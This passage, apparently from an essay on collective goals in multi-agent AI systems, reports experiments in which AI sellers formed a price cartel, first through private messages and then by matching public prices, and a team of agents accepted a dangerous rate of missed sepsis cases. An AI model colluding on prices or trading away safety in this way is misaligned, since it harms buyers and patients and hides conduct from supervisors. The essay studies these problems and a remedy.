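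If the group votes on the facts and acts on the result, it will attempt the rescue, although two of its three members would not. Even with an accurate description of each agent, an observer can't predict this without knowing how the group makes decisions.

One of Anthropic's experiments fits the idea of a group goal quite well. Three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market, each instructed to maximize its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. An observer who had described the sellers as a cartel that aims to keep prices high would have predicted this price matching.

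However, a population can look as if it has a goal when it has none. In the song experiment, groups with the same model and the same songs settled on different favorites because of their early choices. An observer who saw only one group might well have said that it preferred a particular song. The three agents fighting over a program had no common goal until they agreed on a truce. Even the cartel can be explained without a common goal, since high prices helped each seller follow its own instructions. One could test for a common goal by offering a single seller a large, certain profit for undercutting the others once and seeing whether it refuses.

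Describing a group as one agent also hides facts that a supervisor may need. "The team accepted a dangerous level of missed sepsis cases" fairly describes what Srinivasan and colleagues' agents did together, but it doesn't suggest what to change. The most reliable remedy changed the agents' responsibilities. The researchers had the manager write down the safety requirements and give one programmer the authority to fix any part of the program, and the teams' safety scores returned to the level of a single agent.
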